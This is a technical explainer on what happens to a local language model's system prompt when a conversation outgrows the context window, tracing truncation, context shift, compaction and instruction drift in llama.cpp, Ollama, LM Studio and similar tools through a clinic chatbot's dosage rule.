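# What happens to system instructions when a local language model runs out of context

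## System prompts, context windows and why small machines run out of room

A system prompt is the block of standing instructions that an operator, the person or organisation deploying a language model, puts before every conversation. It usually gives the model a role and a tone, and often some rules, such as subjects to avoid or questions to pass on to a human. Many operators rent their model from a large provider. Others download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model on a desktop computer or a small server, perhaps because the conversations are private. A program called a runtime, such as llama.cpp or Ollama, loads the weights and does the computing.

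A model can only work with a limited amount of text at once. On a small machine that limit is often low, and the system prompt counts towards it. When a conversation exceeds the limit, software has to either remove text or refuse to continue. Some programs delete the system prompt, including the operator's rules, while others protect it, so an operator needs to know which program removes the text.

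### How a rule reaches the model

Suppose a clinic runs a small model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (about eight billion weights), as a reception chatbot. Patients ask it about opening hours, appointments and repeat prescriptions. The system prompt contains the line "do not give dosage advice, refer to the pharmacist".

That line reaches the model as tokens, the units it reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, so a 350-token system prompt is roughly 1,400 characters, or one long paragraph.

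The chatbot application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the operator's instructions, "user" for the patient, and "assistant" for the model's replies. Before the model receives the conversation, a chat template, which is a formatting recipe that comes with the model, turns the list into one continuous sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running models, says, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens, though!"

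Meta's *Llama 3.1* prompt guide gives the exact layout for the clinic's model. The text opens with one special token. Two more enclose the word "system", followed by the system prompt and an end-of-turn token. The patient's message comes next, in the same wrapping but with the word "user". The template ends with the header of an assistant message, which the model then writes. Markers differ even between models with the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make such models perform drastically worse.

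The model can distinguish the clinic's rule from a patient's messages only by its position and the few marker tokens around it, which training has taught the model to treat as a sign of instructions. The model doesn't store the rule anywhere else. Once the rule's tokens are gone, the model behaves as if the clinic had never written it, with only whatever caution its developers trained into the weights.

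### The same history, sent again at every turn

Most interfaces treat each turn of a chat as a fresh request, even though the chat feels like one continuing exchange. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes every text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history each time. Local software mostly works the same way. Ollama's chat interface, for example, takes the history as an array of messages with roles. When the clinic's fourteenth patient question arrives, the application sends the system prompt, all thirteen earlier exchanges and the new question.

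The application therefore controls what the model "remembers". Anthropic points out that a developer can write the earlier assistant turns by hand. A developer can also leave some out, and an application that trims its message list before sending it to the runtime may drop the rule.

LM Studio, a desktop program for running local models, is one exception. It stores the conversation itself, so the application sends only the new message and an identifier, as LM Studio's *Stateful Chats* explains. OpenAI offers something similar, and Anthropic has it in beta. The history is no shorter for the model, and OpenAI still bills all earlier input tokens in such a chain as input. For an operator, this may be a slight disadvantage, because what gets cut when space runs out can then depend on software the operator did not write.

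### What a token costs in memory

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can work with at once, as configured in the software that runs it. It has to hold both the prompt and the model's answer. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, OpenAI counts the reasoning tokens too.

Memory is the main reason local context windows are small. Llama 3.1 is a transformer, a stack of layers that process the token sequence one after another. In each layer, an operation called attention computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the layer compares the newest token with the keys of all the earlier ones and blends their values according to how well they match. The keys and values of old tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the runtime stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The prompt's tokens go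 in first, and each token the model writes adds another entry.

Raschka, in *kv cache calculations*, works out its size for many models. For standard attention at a fixed precision, each token takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, a key-value head is one of several parallel sets of keys and values in a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each list. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the 8B model 32 layers and 8 key-value heads. Its width of 4,096, spread over 32 attention heads, makes the head dimension 128. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number:

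2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token

gangmuk (2025), in *Memory bandwidth and latency for KV load*, arrives at the same figure. A window of 4,096 tokens then needs 0.5 GiB, and one of 131,072 tokens, the longest Meta trained the model for, needs 16 GiB. The weights themselves, if the operator compresses them to 4 bits each as hobbyists commonly do, take up only about 4 GB. At full length the cache would be roughly four times the size of the model.

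Llama 3's design already reduces memory use by sharing one set of keys and values among every four of its 32 attention heads. If each head had its own set, a token would take up 512 KiB and the full window 64 GiB.

Actual memory use tends to be somewhat higher than the formula's result, as Raschka notes, because runtimes add padding and working buffers. Witt measured the same steady rise in *What Is Context Length in LLMs and How It Impacts Your VRAM*, running a compressed version of the larger Qwen3 30B with a memory-saving attention method. The model used 19 GB of graphics memory with a window of 16,000 tokens and 42 GB with one of 256,000. For graphics cards with 8 to 16 GB, common in gaming computers, Witt suggests a model of about seven billion weights with a window of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

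Operators can reduce memory use by storing the cache at lower precision or choosing a newer model. With 4-bit numbers, Witt's total at 256,000 tokens fell from 42 GB to 25 GB. By Raschka's figures, Google's small Gemma 4 E2B adds only 18 KiB per token, or 2.25 GiB at 131,072 tokens, and less in practice because most of its layers discard older entries. Qwen3 8B, however, adds 144 KiB per token, slightly more than Llama. How much a small machine limits the context window therefore depends a good deal on the model, and for some recent models memory is a fairly weak reason to keep the window small.

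### The window on the label and the window in use

Memory isn't the whole story, though, because many operators never choose a window at all. They get a default.

Meta's developers trained Llama 3 first on sequences of 8,000 tokens and then extended it to 128,000. Descriptions of the model give the second number, which is a maximum. The runtime, or the program that wraps it, sets the window a conversation actually gets. According to Docker's *Configuration options*, Docker Model Runner, a tool for running models locally, gives a model 4,096 tokens by default when it uses llama.cpp, though some models get a different default. Its "inspect" command displays the model's maximum but not the configured size, so an operator who checks Llama 3.1 this way could see a number 32 times larger than the window in use.

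llama.cpp's own server program behaves differently when someone starts it directly. According to the manual page in Debian's *llama-server*, as of August 2026 it takes the window from the model by default, and it may then shrink settings that the operator left open until everything fits the machine's memory, with 4,096 tokens as the default floor for the window. Ollama also looks at the hardware, and Ollama's *Context length* gives 4,000 tokens as the default for machines with less than 24 GiB of graphics memory. The same weights on the same computer can therefore end up with quite different windows, depending on which program loaded them.

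Large hosting companies also offer less context than a model's stated maximum. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of public documents about a later Meta model family, lists one model with a stated maximum of 10 million tokens. Cloudflare initially served it with 131,000 and Amazon's Bedrock service with 3.5 million. The survey recommends treating context length as "a per-endpoint contract rather than a fixed model constant", which is sound advice for a reception desk too.

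### The fifteenth exchange

Say the clinic's chatbot has a window of 4,096 tokens. The system prompt takes 350 of them, and each exchange, a patient's question plus the model's answer, takes 250. For simplicity, these figures include the marker tokens.

| Exchanges so far | Tokens in total | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 3,496 |
| 10 | 2,850 | 1,246 |
| 14 | 3,850 | 246 |
| 15 | 4,100 | none (4 too many) |

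The context window has room for fourteen exchanges. The fifteenth exceeds it by four tokens, probably while the model is writing its reply, since a normal question would still fit in the 246 tokens left. Fifteen exchanges is not a long conversation for someone sorting out a prescription. If the patient now asks how many tablets to take, the clinic's rule can fail in three ways, each needing a different remedy.

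The first is truncation, in which software removes tokens or whole messages so that the rest fits. Software that starts with the oldest text removes the system prompt first, because it comes at the beginning. It can instead keep the system prompt and remove the first exchange, which frees 250 tokens and leaves the rule in the context.

Truncation is hard to notice from the answers alone. *The context window* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching resource, reports a test in which staff asked Qwen3 14B, running in Ollama, to summarise the six parts of an Oscar Wilde poem of about 5,215 tokens. With a window of 2,048 tokens, only the end of the poem remained, but the model still produced six confident summaries, most of them invented. At 8,192 tokens, the whole poem fit and the summaries were accurate. The test covered one model and one poem, and the missing text was from a document rather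 than a rule. Still, nothing in the short-window answer showed that text was missing, and a chatbot that has lost its dosage rule could sound just as confident.

In compaction, software replaces older parts of the conversation with something shorter, usually a summary that a model writes. It typically starts before the window is full. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) expresses the trigger as

ℓ(H) ≥ α × L

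where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the context limit and α is a fraction that the software sets. From then on the model works from the compacted version. With α at 0.8 the clinic's threshold would be about 3,277 tokens, and if the software counted the system prompt, compaction would set in after the twelfth exchange, at 3,350. The danger is in the wording of the summary. "The patient asked about opening hours and a repeat prescription" may be a perfectly good account of the conversation and contain no rule at all. A vaguer version of the rule, such as "be careful with medication", could also let a dosage answer through.

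Many programs leave the system prompt out of compaction, which protects the clinic as long as the dosage rule is in that prompt. *Governance Decay* (2026) concentrates on rules that enter the conversation another way, such as in a user's message or a policy document that the model opens with a tool. The protection for system messages doesn't cover these rules. If a receptionist typed the dosage rule into the chat, the summariser would treat it like any other old message. As a remedy, the paper tests a form of pinning, which means exempting chosen text from removal or putting it back afterwards. In this case, the software reinserts the rule after every compaction.

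In the third failure, instruction drift, all 350 tokens of the system prompt are still in the window, but the model follows them less and less as the conversation grows. A related problem appeared in the New Mexico test. Asked about a scene in the middle of the poem, the model picked the wrong passage even with a window of 16,384 tokens, three times the length of the text, and gave word for word the same wrong answer as at 8,192. Failing to find a fact is not quite the same as ceasing to obey a rule, but in both cases the text is present and has too little effect on the answer.

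A larger window postpones truncation and compaction, but it doesn't help when a model fails to follow a rule that is still in its context. By allowing longer conversations, it may also give this kind of drift more time to develop. An operator can tell the cases apart by logging the exact token sequence that the runtime feeds to the model. After truncation or a bad summary, the dosage line is missing from the log or has changed. With drift, the line is still at the top as the clinic wrote it.

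## llama.cpp: from deleting old tokens to refusing the request

Docker Model Runner, LM Studio and several other local tools run models through llama.cpp, so the way it handles a full context window affects many operators who never start it themselves. Until August 2025, its server program, llama-server, deleted old tokens to make room, and by default the system prompt was among the first deleted. The current server rejects a conversation that doesn't fit, so the application has to decide what to cut. Operators can still re-enable part of the old behaviour, and some machines presumably still run old builds.

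### A context shift, step by step

The deletion is called a context shift. It happens in the middle of a reply, when the model has filled the window and still has more to write. In build 7965, whose source code is in Debian's *server-context.cpp*, the steps are:

1. The server checks whether the window has only one free place left. With the clinic's 4,096 tokens, that happens when the cache holds 4,095. The older code calls this count n_past.
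2. It sets n_keep, the number of tokens to protect at the start. This is the value of the `--keep` option, plus one if the model's text opens with a special start token, as Llama's does.
3. The remaining tokens are n_left = n_past − n_keep. Unless the request gives another number, half of them go: n_discard = n_left / 2, rounded down.
4. The server deletes n_discard tokens from the KV cache, beginning just after the protected part, and renumbers the later ones so that they follow on directly. The model then carries on with its sentence.

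By the fifteenth question, the clinic's system prompt and fourteen exchanges take up 3,850 tokens. If the question, about how many tablets to take, adds 50, the model can write 195 tokens before the shift. The `--keep` setting, which is 0 unless the operator changes it, determines what the model loses.

| Setting | Tokens protected | Tokens deleted | What goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `--keep 0` | 1 | 2,047 | The system prompt, six exchanges and most of the seventh |
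| `--keep 350` | 351 | 1,872 | Seven exchanges and half of the eighth |
| `--keep -1` ("all") | 3,901 | 97 | The beginning of the reply in progress |

With the default setting, the dosage rule is in the cache for only the first 195 tokens of the model's answer. The answer could begin by sending the patient to the pharmacist and then give a number of tablets a paragraph later. With `--keep 350`, the rule stays in the cache through this shift and all later ones, because every deletion begins after the protected part.

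The option counts tokens rather than messages, so the operator has to count the system prompt's tokens after the chat template has added its markers. The setting also doesn't update when someone edits the prompt. If the clinic extends its prompt to 420 tokens and leaves `--keep` at 350, a shift deletes the prompt's last 69 tokens, which may well include the newest rule.

The remaining cache entries were computed while the rule was still present, so they may retain some trace of it, but that is not enough to rely on for dosage advice.

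### Why "keep all" fails in a chat

Setting `--keep` to −1 protects the whole prompt from deletion. This makes sense when a user supplies one fixed text for the model to continue. In a chat, however, the prompt is the whole history so far, so the only tokens left to delete are the ones the model has just written.

Chainfire ran into this in November 2023 and reported it in *Infinite loop of "context shift"*. The setup was llama.cpp build 1492 running a coding model, DeepSeek Coder 33B, with a 6,120-token window. The last request in the log had 2,224 tokens, of which 336 were already in the cache and 1,888 were new, and n_keep was also 2,224. Chainfire's command doesn't set `--keep`, so the "all" setting presumably came from the script that translated between the application and the server. Each shift removed 1,947 tokens of the model's own reply. The log's timestamps are consistent with the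 model continuing to write at normal speed, and the server accepted no other request until Chainfire restarted it.

Chainfire more often saw a different line: n_keep = 4,092, n_left = 2, n_discard = 1. The server caps the protected part at the window size minus four, so "keep all" produces these values when the history fills a 4,096-token window. Chainfire's system prompt also contained a conduct rule telling the model to refuse politically sensitive questions and anything else outside computer science. The rule was protected from deletion, but each shift freed only one token, which made the chat useless.

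### A prompt that is too long on arrival

Older servers could also lose the system prompt before the model had written anything, if the application sent a history that was too long for the context window.

*server : remove self-extend features*, a change to the older server's code, shows the method. The server subtracted n_keep from the window size and halved the result to get a block size. It then removed whole blocks, again starting just after the protected part, until the rest fitted. At the time, one switch controlled both this truncation and context shift. A comment in the same code proposes a separate setting for truncation, on the grounds that context shift should apply only during generation.

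llama.cpp's own tests show how much of a prompt the server could delete. A llama.cpp server can answer several conversations at once, each in its own slot, and in the version tested the slots divided the window equally. In build 6641, *test_ctx_shift.py* gives the server a 512-token window and two slots, so each slot has 256 tokens. It then sends a 301-token prompt. The server removes one block of 128 tokens and keeps the last 173. In an earlier version of the test, with 128 tokens per slot, the server removed three blocks of 64 from the same prompt and kept the last 109.

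In the first of these tests, the model then writes 96 tokens. This brings the total from 173 to 269, so the slot overflows again during the reply and a context shift removes about 127 more tokens. The request therefore loses tokens twice, and the test passes only if the server returns HTTP status 200, which means success.

If the clinic's server divides a 4,096-token window between two slots, each patient gets 2,048 tokens, which is enough for six exchanges instead of fourteen. An operator who tested the chatbot alone, with one slot, would overestimate how long the rule lasts.

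### How long each loss lasts

A context shift changes only the cache, and the application sends the full history again with the next question. The server compares the new prompt with the cache and, because they differ almost from the start, recomputes what is missing. This puts the rule back in the window, so it was missing for only part of one reply.

The repair works only if the resent history and the new question fit in the window. Normally they don't, because a shift occurs only when the conversation has already filled the window. The clinic's sixteenth request, again with a 50-token question, would come to 4,150 tokens. The request can fit if the application sends back less than the model had in its window, for example by leaving out the model's reasoning or trimming the history.

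If the application sends everything, an older server with truncation switched on removes 2,048 tokens from the sixteenth request, including the system prompt, and leaves 2,102. Each later request is longer, so the server cuts it too, and the clinic's chatbot keeps answering without its rule even though the application sends the rule every time. Setting `--keep 350` would have protected the rule from this cut as well.

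Repeated truncation also slowed the server. In *server : avoid breaking KV cache when prompt >= n_ctx*, prfd explained that cutting the prompt before generation made the stored cache unusable, and proposed a separate, adjustable size for that cut. The project closed the proposal without adopting it.

### Fluent without its instructions

Simply deleting text from the front of a model's context can make it produce nonsense. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2023) reports a test in which Llama 2 13B read a long book with only the latest 1,024 tokens in its cache. Its perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token, rose above 5,000. When the cache held the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.4.

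The explanation is that in most transformers, the attention weights a token gives to itself and earlier tokens must add up to one, even when hardly any of those tokens are relevant. All later tokens can attend to the first ones, so models learn during training to put the surplus weight there. Xiao and colleagues call these first tokens attention sinks. Without them, the surplus falls on other tokens and distorts the result.

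The content of the first tokens hardly matters. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four with line breaks, perplexity was 5.6, almost as good as with the original tokens. In a similar test on Llama 2 7B, keeping just one initial token prevented nearly all of the rise in perplexity.

llama.cpp protects the start token of a model that uses one, even with `--keep 0`. The clinic's model would therefore probably go on writing fluent sentences after a shift, because it still has its sink, and the 349 tokens of instructions behind that sink would be gone. A patient reading the answer has nothing to notice.

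The operator has a little more information. In build 7965, the server logs a warning at every shift, with the values of n_keep, n_left and n_discard. It also sets a field called "truncated", which the test reads from the server's plain text-completion interface. The log warning is better evidence of a shift than this field, because the same test file also checks that the field is set when a reply with no length limit simply stops after 120 tokens.

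### The change to refusal

Refusing the request was optional at first. *server : add --no-context-shift option* let operators turn off the deletion of old tokens, and the server then returned an error when a prompt was too long. For some time the error message included the advice to "try increasing the context size or enable context shift". Increasing the context size was sound advice, but enabling context shift without setting `--keep` would stop the error by allowing the server to delete the system prompt.

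On 19 August 2025 the project made refusal the default. llama.cpp's founder, Georgi Gerganov, writing as ggerganov (2025), explained that context shift had been useful with models that only continue a text, but now "is causing a lot of confusion". Asked about its use in chats, he strongly recommended against it, because it can destroy the structure of the chat template and so degrade the answers. In the clinic example, the default shift stops deleting 198 tokens into the seventh exchange, so the surviving text begins partway through an old answer, with no marker showing who wrote it. Gerganov's reasons were quality and confusion, but refusal also helps protect operators' rules.

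For a few weeks, operators who re-enabled context shift also got truncation of long prompts. On 9 October 2025, *server : host-memory prompt caching* (ggerganov, 2025) removed the truncation code as "obsolete and not useful anymore".

| llama-server settings and dates | When a reply fills the window | When a prompt arrives too long |
|---|---|---|
| Default until 19 August 2025 | Deletes old tokens and continues | Deletes blocks and answers |
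| Default since then | Ends the reply | Returns an error |
| Context shift switched on, until 9 October 2025 | Deletes old tokens and continues | Deletes blocks and answers |
| Context shift switched on, since then | Deletes old tokens and continues | Returns an error |

By default, the server now either passes the model the application's whole prompt or refuses the request. If an operator turns on context shift, the model can still lose the rule during a long reply, but the server no longer cuts it from every later request.

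An application can only react to a refusal that it recognises, and llama.cpp's developers made refusals easier to recognise in stages. In September 2025, *server: add exceed_context_size_error type* (ngxson, 2025) gave the error its own name. But in streaming mode, which sends a reply piece by piece, the server still reported success and put the error inside the response. In October 2025, llama.cpp's *server : return HTTP 400 if prompt exceeds context length* corrected this and removed the advice to enable context shift.

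*How to solve the context size issues with context packing* (Philippe, 2026), a post on Docker's blog, reproduces a complete error message. The server reported that the request had 8,860 tokens and the context window had 8,192. An application can subtract one from the other to find the minimum number of tokens it has to remove.

A reply that runs out of room is harder to interpret. In May 2025, *server : do not return error when running out of context* (ngxson, 2025) stopped the server from treating this as an error when context shift is off. The server now ends the reply and gives "length" as the reason. The clinic's patient would get a reply of about 195 tokens that cuts off mid-sentence. That is unhelpful, but the dosage rule stays in context for the whole reply.

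### A larger window by default

Over the same period, the project also raised the server's default context window. An older Debian manual page gives the default as 4,096 tokens. That page lists a shared cache for all slots as off by default, so it describes a build from before 2 November 2025, when the cache setting changed. By August 2026 the default window had become the model's own maximum. For Llama 3.1 8B, that leaves room for 522 of the clinic's exchanges if the machine has enough memory, more than a receptionist's chatbot would usually need. A machine that can only manage the 4,096-token minimum still has room for just fourteen.

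A change on 2 November 2025, recorded on llama.cpp's *Server tests* page, gave the server four slots that share one cache, so by default the slots no longer divided the context window into fixed shares. According to Debian's newer manual, the shared cache is on by default only if the number of slots is left on automatic. Operators who set the number themselves should check how much of the window each conversation gets.

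In February 2026, *server : add chat truncation to keep chat going* (ltoniazzi, 2026) proposed bringing truncation back in a form better suited to chats. The server would remove old parts of a conversation once it passed a threshold. The commits group the messages by turn and then apply the chat template, so the cut would fall between turns instead of inside an answer. ltoniazzi later returned the proposal to draft and reworked it to handle images, and it was still open in early March 2026. Unless the project adopts something like it, a llama.cpp chat that outgrows its context window can continue only if the application shortens the conversation.

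### What the application does next

Apple's on-device model also refuses requests that exceed its context window, which holds 4,096 tokens for instructions, prompts and answers together. Apple's *LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.exceededContextWindowSize(_:)* advises developers to start a new session after the error. This is crude, because the patient loses the conversation, but it preserves the clinic's instructions if the application supplies them at the start of each session.

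Some applications pass the error on to the user without explaining it. In the forum thread *Obsidian Copilot*, a user of a note-taking assistant connected to LM Studio described getting a few good answers and then the message "(no status code or body)". LM Studio's console showed that the request had failed because the number of tokens to keep from the initial prompt exceeded the context length. The user guessed that some cache needed clearing.

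Since a September 2025 change by qnixsynapse (2025), the desktop app Jan treats a reply that ends because of "length" as having run out of context and displays a clear error message. The same change repaired Jan's own switch for context shift. Previously, Jan only passed llama.cpp a setting to turn the feature off, which was enough while it was on by default. After August 2025, Jan had to turn it on explicitly. Users can again get uninterrupted replies by turning the switch on, but this brings back the deletion described above, and the system prompt may be deleted too unless something also sets the number of tokens to keep.

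Other applications shorten the history before they send it. The safest designs treat the system prompt as separate from the conversation, as kani, a programming library for chat applications, does by default. According to kani's *Build the Chat Prompt*, it always includes the system prompt and any messages the developer has marked for inclusion, then fills the remaining space with the most recent messages. It also reserves room for the answer. If the clinic reserved 250 tokens, kani would send the rule, the new question and about thirteen earlier exchanges. On the fifteenth question, kani would drop the oldest exchange, perhaps the one about opening hours.

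React Native ExecuTorch, a library for running models on phones, keeps the system prompt separate from the history in its programming interface. Software Mansion's *Interface* page shows that a function that selects messages receives the two as separate arguments, so code that trims the history doesn't touch the prompt by accident. The library's *context strategies* include a sliding window that can reserve 1,000 tokens for the answer and, by default, drops an assistant message if the question it answered has been removed. In both libraries, developers can substitute their own selection code, and the system prompt is then protected only if that code keeps it. Code that sends only the last four messages will drop the clinic's rule after two exchanges, well before the window is full. Ollama makes a similar selection inside the runtime.

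Philippe's program summarises the history instead. When it estimates that the conversation has reached 5,120 tokens, a second model with 1.5 billion weights writes the summary. In the example run, this cut the history from 4,886 tokens to 153. The program then builds a new prompt from the summary, the system instructions, some reference material and the user's latest message. The instructions come from a file, so they return word for word even if the summary is poor, but a rule typed into the chat isn't saved separately.

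LocalAI, another program that can run models through llama.cpp, has a comparable feature, which is off by default according to its *Context compression*. When turned on, it replaces the oldest complete turns with a summary in a system message. The operator's prompt isn't a turn, so it probably stays, but the clinic would want to confirm that in a log before relying on it.

### LM Studio's three settings

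LM Studio lets developers choose what happens when generated text outgrows the window. LM Studio's *LLMPredictionConfigInput* lists three policies:

- `stopAtLimit` ends the reply and reports "contextLengthReached". This is more informative than llama.cpp's "length".
- `truncateMiddle` keeps the system prompt and the first user message and removes text from the middle.
- `rollingWindow` keeps a moving window and truncates past messages.

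For the clinic, the first two are safe choices. `truncateMiddle` lets the conversation continue while keeping the dosage rule and the patient's first message, which often explains what they need. The description of `rollingWindow` doesn't mention the system prompt. It may be exempt, but an operator with rules to protect has no reason to risk losing them when `truncateMiddle` is documented to keep them.

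*Context Compactor*, a third-party plugin for LM Studio, summarises older messages once the conversation takes up 60 per cent of the window. It reads the system prompt from LM Studio's settings. Old messages stay on the screen, but the model receives only the summary and the recent part of the conversation. A receptionist who had typed the dosage rule into the chat could scroll up, see it, and reasonably assume that the model was still receiving it. By default, the plugin leaves the latest 6,000 tokens untouched, which is more than the clinic's entire window, so on a small machine someone would have to lower that number first.

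LM Studio's newer app, Bionic, compacts long conversations automatically. It can use an AGENTS.md file, which commonly holds a project's standing instructions to an AI assistant. According to LM Studio's *Changelog* (2026), version 1.2.1, released in November 2026, fixed a bug where those instructions disappeared after compaction. The file on disk would have been intact, so an operator who checked it would not have discovered the problem.

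## Ollama: dropping old messages while trying to keep the system prompt

When a conversation is too long, llama.cpp's current server rejects it, whereas Ollama normally shortens it and answers anyway. In an ordinary chat, Ollama removes whole messages, oldest first, and puts the system prompt back in front of the rest, so the clinic's dosage rule survives the most common kind of overflow. Users often mistakenly describe this as dropping the earliest text, which would remove the system prompt first. The rule can still disappear when a single message is very long, when an answer is very long, or when the rule doesn't have the role "system".

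### How Ollama chooses the messages

In version 0.5.13, from early 2025, Ollama assembles the model's input in a function named `chatPrompt`. It works backwards from the end of the conversation:

1. It keeps the newest message, whatever its length.
2. It moves back one message, collects every system message older than that point and places these in front. It then runs everything through the chat template, together with the descriptions of any tools the model can use, and counts the tokens.
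3. If the total fits the window, which Ollama calls `num_ctx`, it keeps the message and repeats step 2 with the next older one.
4. At the first total that doesn't fit, it stops. The final prompt consists of the system messages it last collected and the messages it had already accepted.

Suppose the clinic's system prompt is 350 tokens, each question is 50 and each answer is 200. At the sixteenth question, the full history is 4,150 tokens, 54 more than the window. With the system prompt, the new question and fourteen earlier exchanges, `chatPrompt` reaches 3,900 tokens. Adding the answer from the first exchange would bring the total to 4,100, so it stops adding messages. The model loses the first question and its answer, perhaps about opening hours, but still has the dosage rule at the top. An older llama.cpp server would, by default, have deleted the rule from the same request.

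The selection is fairly crude in other ways. The function stops at the first message that doesn't fit, so it never checks whether a shorter, older one would. If a patient pastes a 2,000-token leaflet into the second question, the function eventually drops the first exchange along with the leaflet, even if there is plenty of room for that exchange. The function also handles messages one at a time, so the remaining history can begin with an answer whose question was dropped. For most models that accept images, version 0.5.13 counts each image as 768 tokens, so a photo of a medicine box would push out about three of the clinic's exchanges.

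Ollama keeps system messages even if the application adds them halfway through a conversation. Once the surrounding messages are gone, `chatPrompt` moves these system messages to the front with the original prompt. This is good for rules, but an application that adds a system message at every turn will gradually leave less room in the window for the conversation.

### When the first message is too long

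Suppose a patient opens the chat by pasting in 4,000 tokens of hospital discharge papers and asking how many tablets to take. The conversation has only two messages, the system prompt and the patient's.

`chatPrompt` keeps the patient's message without counting its tokens. It then moves back to the system prompt and looks for system messages older than the system prompt, but there are none to collect. The two messages together have 4,350 tokens, so it stops, having accepted only the patient's message. The model receives 4,000 tokens of discharge papers and no instructions from the clinic.

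This is evidently a mistake, because according to the comment above the function, it always includes the system messages. It also depends on the length of the conversation. If the patient had asked about opening hours before pasting the papers, the function would have stopped at the answer about opening hours. The system prompt is older than that answer, so the function would have collected and kept it.

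The system message at risk is usually the one directly before the newest message. Some applications repeat important rules there so the model reads them just before it answers. If the clinic did this and a patient's message was too long, version 0.5.13 would drop the reminder and keep the original system prompt.

Enormous opening messages are probably rare in chatbots, but many programs use a model for single tasks, such as summarising a letter or sorting incoming email. Each of these requests consists of one system prompt and one message, so version 0.5.13 removes the operator's rules whenever a document takes the total over the context window.

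The flaw is certain only for version 0.5.13, and later versions may have fixed it. Operators can test their own version with a debugging option added in August 2025. If a request sets `_debug_render_only` to true, Ollama returns the finished prompt instead of calling the model. The clinic could send its system prompt with one overlong message and search the returned prompt for the word "pharmacist".

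### When the remaining messages are still too long

`chatPrompt` can also keep the rule but produce a prompt that is too long, because it doesn't drop system messages or the newest message. If the patient pastes the discharge papers as a third question, the prompt has 350 + 4,000 = 4,350 tokens. Ollama's server passes this prompt to the runner, the part of Ollama that feeds tokens to the model, and the runner has to cut it.

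A log line in the GitHub discussion *Ollama truncating input prompt context size* shows such a cut in version 0.12.5, in October 2025. The user ran Google's Gemma 3 4B behind RAGFlow, an application that answers questions about documents. The prompt had 4,339 tokens and the window held 4,096, so the runner protected the first four tokens and removed 243 others. The user said this cut off the instruction and made the model hallucinate.

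The same user had set the maximum to 8,192 tokens in two places in RAGFlow, but Ollama was still running the model with 4,096. RAGFlow's setting had apparently never reached Ollama. Someone who looked only at RAGFlow's settings page would have expected the whole prompt to fit with room to spare.

The log doesn't record where the runner made the cut, but the user's account fits a cut directly after the four protected tokens. In the clinic's case, the runner would then remove 254 tokens of the system prompt and leave its last 92. Moving the dosage rule to the end of the system prompt probably wouldn't protect it for long, because the shortened prompt fills the window completely and the model still has to write an answer. The runner has to make room again almost immediately, and it deletes another block from the same place.

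### When the answer is too long

That second deletion is a context shift. According to Ollama's cache code, the runner in version 0.5.13 performs it much as older llama.cpp servers did. It keeps a protected section at the start of the context and deletes the older half of the rest.

This can happen often in a long chat because `chatPrompt`, unlike the kani library, fills the window without reserving space for the answer. From the clinic's fifteenth question onwards, the prompt has 3,900 tokens, which leaves 196 for the reply. A normal 200-token answer overflows just before its end. If the patient asks for a full explanation and the answer runs to 400 tokens, the model loses the rule about halfway through.

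The option `num_keep` sets how many tokens at the start are protected. In Ollama's source code from mid-2025, the default is four, a minimal value meant to avoid problems with context shifts, according to a comment in the code. In Llama 3.1's format, those four tokens are the start token and the header that marks a system message, so the default keeps the text fluent but protects none of the clinic's instructions.

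After a shift during the fifteenth answer, that header is still there, but it is now followed directly by roughly the last 50 tokens of the model's seventh answer. Small talk about appointments would take the place of the operator's rules. It is hard to predict how far the model would treat this fragment as a system instruction.

`chatPrompt` puts the system prompt back for the next question, so the rule is missing only while the model writes the end of a long answer. This can happen each time an answer is long.

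In version 0.5.13, raising `num_keep` to 350 protects the clinic's rule during a context shift, just as `--keep 350` does in llama.cpp. It doesn't help when a patient pastes in discharge papers at the start, because the final prompt doesn't include the system prompt, so the setting would protect the first 350 tokens of the discharge papers instead.

### Rules that don't have the role "system"

When choosing which messages to keep, Ollama identifies operator instructions only by their role. A dosage rule that a receptionist typed into the first exchange would be gone by the sixteenth question. So would a policy that the application pastes into the first user message because the model has no system role.

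Ollama also has a simpler interface, named "generate", which takes a single text instead of a list of messages. An application that builds a chat with it might join the rule and the whole history into one prompt. Ollama then has no separate messages to drop, so if the prompt is too long, the runner can only cut tokens.

The generate interface can also carry a conversation forward through a field named `context`. Each response includes this field, which encodes the conversation so far as a list of numbers, and the application can send that list back with the next request. The list doesn't record roles, so message selection can't work on it either.

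An application can also lose a rule in the generate interface without any overflow. Ollama lets operators store a default system prompt with a model, but text in a generate request's `system` field overrides it. If the clinic's rule is only in the stored prompt, an application that sends "You are a friendly receptionist" in that field replaces the rule from the first question.

### How large the window is

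How soon any of this happens depends on a default that Ollama has changed repeatedly. An older list of frequently asked questions from Ollama gives 2,048 tokens. A newer version of the list from Ollama gives 4,096 for all machines. The documentation page on context length, also from Ollama, now makes the default depend on graphics memory:

| Default window | Where it applies | Clinic exchanges that fit |
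|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | Older versions | 6 |
| 4k | Less than 24 GiB of graphics memory | 14 |
| 32k | 24 to 48 GiB | About 129 |
| 256k | 48 GiB or more | 522, because Llama 3.1 itself stops at 131,072 tokens |

The list of questions and the context-length page still disagree about larger machines. For a small reception computer they agree closely enough.

A default that depends on hardware can mislead an operator during testing. Suppose the clinic's developer tests the chatbot on a workstation with 32 GiB of graphics memory and gets through a hundred exchanges without any truncation. On the reception computer, which has 8 GiB, the same model and application drop the first exchange at the sixteenth question, and a pasted letter that fit during testing is too long.

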